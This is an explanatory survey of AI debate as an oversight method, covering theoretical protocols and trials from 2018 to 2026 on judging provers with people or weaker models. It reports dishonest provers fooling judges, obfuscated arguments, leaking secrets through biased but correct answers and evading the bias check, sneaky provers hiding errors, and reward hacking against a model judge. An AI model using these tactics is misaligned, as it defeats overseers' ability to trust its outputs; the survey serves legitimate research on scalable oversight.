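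The model also assumes that the provers can predict human answers very accurately, and it treats those answers as the standard of truth. It allows for random variation in them, but if most engineers share a mistaken belief about pumps, the protocol will reproduce the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

### Thirteen bits for 1,024 gates

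In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The count includes bits of both the original input and the transcript.

Their main tool is again cross-examination, this time of a circuit with *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice argues that the circuit's output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1:

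1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output itself, he can point to that.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, and then the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes three more.

The total is log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. A circuit of 1,024 gates needs at most 13 bits, and one of 1,048,576 gates needs at most 23. Making the circuit a thousand times larger adds ten bits, because only the number that the judge uses to find the disputed gate gets longer.

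The same method can shorten other debates. If the judge would have to read a long transcript and do a calculation to decide the winner, Alice can write out the calculation and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input. The converse also holds if the judge may use a polynomial-length table prepared in advance for each input length.

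For many problems, the judge cannot read much less. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 different positions across all possible debates. If the result can depend on any of 1,024 verdicts, the judge therefore needs at least 11 bits. Eleven bits are also enough to check whether every verdict is favourable, because the judge can read ten bits in which Bob names a step and one more for that step's verdict.

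Tossing coins would save at most a few bits. This does not contradict the PCP theorem, because the theorem's constant number of bits does not include the bits the verifier reads from the claim.

The number of queries needed depends on the size of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of one million bits requires only around 20 queries, however difficult the problem. That is right if the circuit to be checked has about as many gates as the input has bits. If it has a million times as many gates as the input has bits, the bound is 43 queries, which is still very few.

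The provers may have to do a lot of work even when the judge reads only a few bits. In the million-gate example, the judge reads 23 bits, while Alice writes more than a million and Bob has to find the wrong one. The 2026 theorems assume that both provers have unlimited computing power.

| Protocol | What the judge does | What the honest provers do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Reads a debate of polynomial length | No limit |
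| Halving, 2023 | Reads about log<sub>2</sub> *T* memory states and checks one step | Work on the order of *T* log *T* |
| Cross-examination, 2023 | Checks one step and the entries it uses | Work on the order of *T* log *T* |
| Noisy judgments, 2023 | Collects on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup> answers about one step | Work on the order of *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T* |
| Query complexity, 2026 | Reads at most log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits | No limit |

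Counting bits also does not measure the judge's time. The engineer's verdict on a shutdown is one bit, but she may need an afternoon with the drawings to reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgments and provers with limited computing power among the open problems for this measure.

### The water plan in a debate

Suppose step 640 of the water plan tells the crew to put ten times the safe dose of chlorine into a reservoir, and every other step is harmless. The program to be checked asks the engineer about each step and counts her objections. Alice claims the count is zero. We can assume the engineer always gives the same answer about the same step.

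Alice writes 1,024 lines, each with the verdict she predicts and the number of objections so far. If she lies about step 640, a competent Bob always exposes it. If she writes "acceptable" for that step, Bob points to the line, the engineer reads the step and objects, and Alice loses. If she admits the objection but leaves the count at zero, Bob points to the count, and anyone can see the mistake.

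In the version with the pump clash, the engineer approves steps 307 and 811 when she reads them one at a time. Alice's 1,024 verdicts and her count of zero are therefore correct, and Bob has no false line to point to. Alice rightly wins, even though the district still loses its water, because the claim in dispute was only that the engineer would approve each step on its own.

A different program can expose the clash by calling for the engineer's verdict on every pair of steps. Alice would then have to write 523,776 verdicts, but Bob would need only 19 bits to name a pair, and the engineer would still read two steps. To cover every group of three steps, Alice would have to write more than 178 million verdicts.

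Alternatively, the program could keep a record of which pumps are in service and show it to the engineer with each step. Alice then has three ways to lie. She can leave pump A in the record after step 307, put it back too early, or claim that the engineer would approve shutting down pump B while pump A is out of service. Each lie is on a particular line that Bob can point to. This takes only 1,024 questions, but whoever writes the program has to realise that pumps matter. A record of pumps would not help if one step closed the only road a repair crew needed for another step.

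In the more open debate of 2018, nobody has to anticipate the kind of fault. Bob can say that steps 307 and 811 leave the station without a pump. Alice might answer that step 790 brings in a temporary one, and Bob might reply that it is too small for the district. The engineer then has to judge whether the pump is large enough. This freedom weakens the guarantee, which depends on Bob noticing that the two steps conflict and on the engineer recognising the better argument.

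### What a winning argument can reveal

A debate that ends in the right verdict can still have effects the judge did not ask for. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a prover can often choose among several sound arguments for the same conclusion. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A prover who also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage can prove the bridge unsafe with evidence that hints at neglect.

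A correct answer can carry extra information. For example, a program might have to find any one of several marked entries in a long list, where three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If it tries entries at random and reports the first marked one it finds, the answer is always correct, but its position is a clue to which half has more marked entries. A program with access to a secret can leak it through its answers by searching one half more often than the other, and every answer will still be correct.

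Holland and colleagues then analyse the protocol for noisy judgments. Suppose Alice knows a secret that is either yes or no. She raises every probability she reports by a small amount Δ if the secret is yes and lowers it by Δ if no. Bob must tolerate small differences because his own estimates are not exact. If Δ is below 1/(2,400*K*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the computation answers yes.

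The transcript then works like repeated tosses of a slightly loaded coin, where the direction of the bias becomes clear only after thousands or millions of tosses. Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* until the secret is almost fully revealed, provided that none of the judge's answers is close to certain.

With *K* = 1 and Δ at its limit of 1/2,400, Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. For a computation of 1,024 steps it is about 0.0002, so this bound gives little cause for concern about the water plan. A prover who selects evidence in ordinary language doesn't need that many steps, because one well-chosen fact about the bridge might be enough.

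Their partial remedy is to let Bob object that Alice's recent reports are all biased in the same direction. The verifier estimates the correct probabilities for the last *W* rounds and averages the differences from Alice's reports, keeping the plus and minus signs so that random errors tend to cancel out and a steady bias remains. If Alice shifts her reports by at least 1/(150*K*√*W*), she wins a debate over a true claim with probability at most 1/150. If she reports without bias, she wins with probability at least 3/5.

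With *K* = 1, a window of 256 rounds is long enough to detect a bias of 1/2,400, and one of 10,000 rounds is long enough to detect a bias of 1/15,000. To do this, the verifier must check every round in the window, whereas previously it had to check only one disputed step.

Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits this strategy, not that it keeps a transcript from revealing anything else. The check tests for a steady bias in one direction, so a prover could evade it by shifting her reports up and down in a prearranged pattern that keeps the average near zero. It would also miss a prover who won the debate about the bridge with accurate evidence that was all about maintenance.

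## Trials on informal questions, 2018–2026: people and language models as judges

The theorems about debate assume that the honest prover can find a false step and that the judge will rule on it correctly. Since 2018, researchers have tested these assumptions with images, film reviews, physics puzzles, stories and mathematics problems. To score a judge, they need to know the right answer when the judge does not, so some hide most of the evidence from the judge and others pick a judge less capable than the provers.

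### Digits, cats and dogs

In the first of these trials, the 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal a few pixels of a hidden image to a classifier, which acted as the judge. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The honest program won 88.9 percent of games with six pixels, which is therefore close to what it would win if both programs played ideally against that judge.

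Moving last helped the honest program, which won 90.4 percent of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first.

The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest program could not show one. The fault in the water plan is also something missing, since steps 307 and 811 conflict only because no step between them brings pump A back.

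Irving and colleagues also built a website for playing a similar game with photographs. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the picture. Suppose Alice truthfully says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that grass would also show green just above or below the spot. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the surroundings, until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play, but they ran no formal trial.

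They warned that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where a judge may start with a mistaken sentiment and refuse to give it up. They suggested choosing questions on which people are biased when they answer alone, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

### One step of an argument per judge

A judge in those games follows the whole debate, however little of the image it reveals. The research organisation Ought went further and gave each judge only one step of an argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) describes an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert:

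1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
2. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.
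4. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step, with a few hundred characters of text, and estimated how likely it was to hold.
5. Ought combined the estimates for each step and accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 individual judgments and 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It classified about 69 percent of the claims correctly, compared with about 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

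Ought chose the two settings behind that figure after seeing the data. These were how to combine several people's estimates of a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. The best choice gave great weight to the most sceptical participant. Three other choices that Ought lists gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent, and most possible choices did poorly.

The results depended so much on the settings because participants disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even when the step was false. Disagreement is especially harmful when every step has to pass. If judges approve a sound step nine times in ten, an argument with five sound steps passes only 59 percent of the time. A lower threshold passes more sound arguments but also more false ones.

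Ought then looked at the mistakes made under one setting, in which nine false claims were accepted and 12 true ones rejected. For eight of the nine false claims, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no sub-claim showed that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation states what a review leaves out.

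Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made their age clear, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. In Ought's description of the pattern, the claim looks more than 60 percent likely given the quotation alone but is less than 10 percent likely given the whole review.

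The same limit also affected true claims. A review may convey that a film is good or avant-garde through two paragraphs of description without ever saying so. For six of the 12 wrongly rejected claims, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a few quotations. Ought gives an example of a paragraph that is clearly favourable as a whole, although no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality.

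Ought expected that it would help to use larger arguments and to let rebutters write in their own words, but it had tried neither. Its staff wrote the claims to suit short arguments, some participants judged several steps of the same argument, and the arguments had at most about five steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well step-by-step judgment can work, but better evidence of how it fails, because the researchers could trace each error to its source.

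### Physics questions

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that require little math. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

Two people who understood the problem acted as provers, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The judge knew less physics and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team was looking for rules that gave honesty a systematic advantage, so they wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules to prevent them. They produced a list of problems and remedies rather than a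 success rate.

Free-form debate did not work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest provers ignored awkward questions or pretended to misunderstand them, and kept returning to their most persuasive point. The team therefore made the provers support each position with two to four short claims. The provers then chose one disputed claim for the next round, repeating this until the judge had only a narrow dispute to decide.

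Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. One dishonest prover argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. The prover could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice.

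The team also met arguments in which every claim was correct but the whole was misleading. An honest prover who has to pick one claim to dispute is then stuck, as Bob was when the engineer approved steps 307 and 811 separately. The team therefore added a question to every round, asking which overall answer is better given all the answers so far. The honest prover can dispute the answer to that question and explain why the claims mislead. The judge then has to assess several claims together again, but only the few in that round.

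Probabilities caused another difficulty. Suppose a component has a 98 percent chance of working, and the dishonest prover claims 99.99 percent. If the judge rewards whoever looks closer to the outcome, the dishonest prover wins 98 percent of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule under which provers maximize their expected score by giving their true estimates.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

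Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither prover can find in reasonable time, though every step looks plausible. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

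Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that neither prover can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Bob knows that *F* is false, so he knows that one of the two claims is false, but he cannot tell which. The first is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because it then leads from a true statement to a false one.

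Alice can support each claim in the same way. For the first, *A*, she picks another unsettled statement *B* and makes two new claims, "if *B*, then *A*" and "if that is so, then *A*". When *A* is true, both hold. When *A* is false, exactly one fails, and *B* determines which. Each round doubles the number of claims, and if *A* is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

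If Bob has to dispute a single step, he picks the flawed one with probability 1/1,024. He can honestly say only that any particular step is 99.9 percent likely to be true. If all 1,024 steps were true, a dishonest Bob could still insist that there was a flaw somewhere and say he didn't know where, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be honest as obfuscated, and she checks twenty random steps and finds nothing wrong. Her confidence that the argument is honest should rise only from 50 percent to 50.5 percent, because an honest argument would always pass this check and an obfuscated one would pass it 98 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, she would have to check 1,014 steps, the same number she would need to find a single bad step in the water plan by random sampling.

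In the doubly-efficient debates of 2023, an honest Bob can always find the false line, because he can recompute each step or predict what the engineer would say about it. But Alice's recipe works because it uses statements that neither prover can check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if honest provers are limited to polynomial-time work, debate can settle only claims in the class MA, for which a single prover writes a proof of manageable length and a verifier that can use randomness checks it. With provers of unlimited power, cross-examination had extended debate to NEXP.

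Judges might learn to recognise such arguments by their form. Barnes and Christiano consider this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have factors although nobody can find them. A dishonest prover might claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest prover could perhaps explain that finding a factor is extremely hard, so a failure to refute either claim is little evidence that the claim is true.

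They found no such giveaway in the physics debates. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any one of their many claims would ruin them. They drew up two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. In one of them, the largest disagreement over any single claim was between probabilities of nearly 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge would often have had to be 99 percent sure to side with the honest prover, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

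Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes mainly from their own attempts.

Barnes and Christiano expect a debate to be trustworthy if the argument is either small enough for the honest prover to find a single flaw or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. Later theoretical work concentrates on robust arguments. Barnes and Christiano doubt that arguments of either kind can justify many important decisions. They think long experience often entitles experts to 90 percent confidence, even when the experts could not write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. An engineer who feels uneasy about a shutdown schedule may be in that position.

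### Questions about a story

Between 2022 and 2024, most debate trials used reading comprehension. The provers have read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who has not read the story, sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the quotations are certified, so the judge can rely on their wording. With two possible answers, one correct, a judge who guesses is right half the time. The talk compares debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

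In the first trials, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one and two turns between people and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The judges worked under a time limit.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues held the debates in free text and let the judge respond between turns. The human debaters were competitive debaters, including half of New York University's debate team. With debaters this skilled, judges did better after a debate than after a consultation. Debates between copies of GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, gave no such benefit.

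Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models. They selected for arguments that persuaded the judge, without using the correct answers, and the resulting debates helped both humans and weaker models acting as judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in which the judge could see everything the provers saw, and their results were more mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate, after a 2023 attempt had found no significant increase.

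These trials suggest that debate helps when the provers are skilled and know something that the judge does not. Hiding the story from the judge creates that difference in knowledge artificially. A judge with enough time could read the story and would need no debate, and a single well-chosen quotation may settle the question. The engineer in the water example has the whole plan but lacks the time to read it and the ability to foresee how its steps will interact. The trials without hidden text, which had mixed results, are therefore closer to her situation.

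### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied a gap in ability instead of a gap in information. They trained language models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. The prover wrote one solution, with no opponent to criticise it, and the verifier estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. Training alternated between two stages:

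1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers and the known answers.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky role trained the verifier against deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues borrow the terms completeness and soundness but use them more loosely than complexity theory does. Their soundness condition covers only cheating provers from the same family of models, and in practice they could test the verifier only against a limited set of attacks. They prove that the ideal version of their game has a stable solution exactly when both properties hold, but the proof assumes a prover that can learn any strategy.

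As training went on, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People who checked the solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately. Kirchner and colleagues had not trained the prover on human judgments, and they were surprised that ease of checking carried over from small models to people. A comparison model trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The researchers call the loss of accuracy that comes with easily checked solutions a "legibility tax".

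However, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. Its errors grew subtler, and GPT-4 rated more of its solution steps as correct. The same process that teaches one prover to write clearly teaches another to hide errors from hurried readers. A developer can discard the sneaky prover, but its success shows that a solution can look easy to check and still be wrong.

Both stages also depend on an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues left the problem of training with few or no known answers to later work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) cite a related method for training mathematical systems, from work by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. They describe it as a debate-like method that developers have already used on a large scale.

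### Training against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported what they describe as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking when the judge is a fixed language model. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone could solve about 67 percent of the test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it.

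Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of earning rewards. In the first, Alice wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the second, Bob read her solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided, and he gained whatever Alice lost. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement.

When Alice worked alone, her rewards rose throughout training, but her accuracy rose and then fell. The judge was approving more and more wrong answers. With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

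| Training method | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the model as judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the model as judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, scored with the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods, or two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse. Without an answer key, a developer would see only the rising rewards and could not tell when to stop. If the task were to write water plans and a model judged them for harm, the plans could become more dangerous while their scores improved.

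An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but adding a round in which Alice answered Bob compensated for this. Debate also improved accuracy when the researchers' prompts pushed the model towards misbehaviour.

These gains depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, his critiques kept getting longer, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post with the same title, report that even in the shorter critiques Bob used bold type and capital letters and declared that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They note that Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution. The 2018 image game also favoured the program that moved last.

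In the cross-examination theorems, Bob can only name a step, which the judge then checks. In these trials the judge reads his prose, so he can win by being persuasive as well as by being right. A word limit gives him less room to persuade, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may also prevent him from explaining a subtle fault. He could easily explain the clash between steps 307 and 811 in 150 words, but might not have room to explain a chain of ten individually harmless steps.

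Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not mind if Bob exaggerates or lies, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts. The method assumes that Alice and Bob do not collude, which they consider reasonable early in training but not for a model that may already be misaligned.

Other recent trials had more mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on an easier set of problems and found that Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly fooled the judge with spurious criticism. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. Rounds of criticism improved accuracy, but improving the critic along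 with the solver added little. This casts some doubt on the original proposal's idea that the benefit comes from two provers pushing each other to improve. It may come simply from giving the judge a second opinion.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their tests covered code, logic and mathematics, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. One opening critique helped the judge as much as a longer exchange with rebuttals. An extra round did help in the Google DeepMind trial, but there Bob was trying to win, so Alice may have had more misleading criticism to answer.

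In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented prover–estimator debate, a protocol that theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They used it to train language models on long texts and questions with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Where the right answers came from

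All of these trials needed a standard against which to score the judge, and most took it from a data set or a book.

| Trial | Judge | What the judge saw | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2018 | An image classifier | Four or six pixels | Labels in the data set |
| Physics, 2019–2020 | People | A debate, for up to ten minutes | Textbook problems with one clear answer |
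| Film reviews, 2020 | People | One step of an argument | Experts who had read the whole review |
| Stories, 2022–2024 | People and language models | Arguments and quotations | An answer key |
| School mathematics, 2024 | A small language model, and people | One written solution | An answer key |
| Competition mathematics, 2026 | A smaller language model | A solution and a critique | An answer key |

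No judge in these trials had to decide whether a plan was harmful. The mathematics results are the least relevant to that question, because a calculation has a correct result whatever the judge thinks of it. The task is informal only because the judge reads an argument in words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call tasks without such a correct result "fuzzy" and leave them to future work. They suggest training with small models and treating a more powerful model's verdict as the truth. Such a trial would measure how well debate reproduces the stronger model's opinions, including any mistakes in them.

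Ought's trial with film reviews is the closest to the water plan case, since the standard was the judgment of people who had read the whole text. In a similar trial, a panel of engineers could study complete plans and decide together which ones would do harm. The trial would then test whether judges who see only single steps or short debates reach the same verdicts. The panel would have to be right about interactions such as the one between steps 307 and 811, which would be easier with short plans. But if a plan is short enough for a panel to assess reliably, a city could also assess it without debate.

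## Sensitivity, 2025–2026: when spot checks of fuzzy judgments are sound

When Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, they expected that people could still trust a debate whose argument stays correct unless it contains many flaws. Three lines of work between 2025 and October 2026 turned this expectation into exact conditions. Roughly, spot-checking a few human judgments is enough if a prover cannot change the conclusion by misstating a few judgments at unknown places in the argument.

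Suppose a prover claims that most of 99 published studies find a drug effective, and names 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, and a checker who reads a few at random will soon find one. If the prover names only 50, a single misreported study is enough to make the claim false, and the checker may have to read all 50 to find it.

### Prover-estimator debate

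Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol for cases where Bob knows that Alice's argument has a flaw but can't find it. They first published it in 2025. In earlier debates, Bob had to name a false sub-claim. Here he only estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, and Alice chooses where to continue:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
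2. Alice divides the claim into *q* sub-claims. An agreed rule, the aggregator, turns answers to the sub-claims into an answer for the whole.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the aggregator turns it into an answer for the whole. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's previous estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
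4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the procedure for it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim. Alice gains if she correctly said that Bob's estimate was too high or too low.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so an honest player who loses a little in the early rounds can win it back when a person finally decides.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims that must all hold. One is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says that the whole claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim is 90 percent likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. Nine times in ten, the judge finds the sub-claim true, and Alice gains the difference of 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If Bob had had to name the false sub-claim, Alice would have won nine times in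 ten.

If all ten sub-claims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates, Alice gains 0.1 whichever sub-claim she picks. The payoffs therefore slightly favour the honest argument, but with 1,024 sub-claims the difference would be only about 0.001.

The difference grows if the conclusion needs only seven of the ten sub-claims. If all ten support the conclusion, Bob has to say that at least four are false to deny it. His estimates then average no more than 60 percent, so Alice can find one that is too low by at least 40 percentage points.

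### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the property that makes this work "stability". A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the answer for the whole has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are coordinated in the most damaging way.

When ten sub-claims must all hold, errors do the most damage if exactly one answer, chosen at random, is wrong. Each answer then has a 10 percent chance of error, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 10. When seven of the ten are enough and all ten are true, four answers must be wrong at once to make the conclusion wrong. If those four are chosen at random, each answer has a 40 percent chance of error, so ρ is 2.5.

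The 2025 version defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem did not hold. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, joined the project and corrected the definition, which now limits each answer's overall chance of being wrong.

Only an honest Alice needs a stable decomposition. Bob can defeat a false claim even if Alice's decomposition is unstable, but an unstable decomposition may leave her unable to defend a true claim. One stable decomposition is enough, but if she can't find one, the protocol rejects her claim even though it may be true.

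Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's task to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading, but can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. A programmer with good tests can satisfy the reviewer even if no single test proves much. If the program fails in a way that neither of them can locate, the programmer will have trouble showing that the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable.

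### A guarantee on average

Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice cannot, on average, gain an advantage from their errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob of limited size can achieve this. They imagine a procedure that starts with uniform guesses and adjusts them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody could carry it out, because each adjustment requires the true answers. But it makes few adjustments, so the resulting Bob would not need much more computing power than Alice.

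The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims, because he assigns a probability to every combination of answers. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when Alice divides claims into a few sub-claims at a time.

This Bob is also built to oppose one particular Alice. The arrangement is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If training changes Alice, Bob has to change too, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice.

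The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. For a small allowance ε, an Alice trained to equilibrium answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if two conditions each fail for at most a fraction ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of the questions, where *d* is the number of levels. The conditions are that Alice can answer all the sub-claims and that the decomposition is stable. For example, if ρ is 4, *d* is 5 and ε is 1 percent, Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time, provided that each condition fails for no more than about one question in 410,000.

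Such an average may be useful to a developer who trains a model on many thousands of questions, but it is less reassuring to a city with one water plan, which cannot know whether its plan is among the 5 percent.

### One prover for robust computations

In July 2026, *How to Avoid Debate* gave protocols that need no opponent. Its authors, Chen, Kalai and Xi, consider it unrealistic to assume that two AI models are equally capable and that one is truthful. They instead assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result does not change if someone alters at most a share ε of the human judgments it uses. The program continues from each altered judgment, which may change its later questions, but only the alterations themselves count toward ε.

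Their simplest protocol uses Kilian's fingerprints:

1. The prover runs the program and lists every question it asks, with the human verdict on each. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of the list.
2. The prover gives a short proof that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that the program asks these questions and accepts when it receives these verdicts.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and a person answers the same questions.

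The short proof cannot show that the verdicts are genuine, because they come from a black box. Checking a sample shows only that most of them are. That is enough if the program is robust, because a robust program that accepts a list of mostly genuine verdicts would also accept the list if every verdict were genuine.

If ε is 10 percent, step 3 takes 20 judgments and misses a list with more than 10 percent false verdicts about 12 percent of the time. Taking 44 judgments lowers this to below 1 percent. Robustness guarantees that any harmful lie shows up in a large share of the places, a guarantee that random sampling of a plan lacked.

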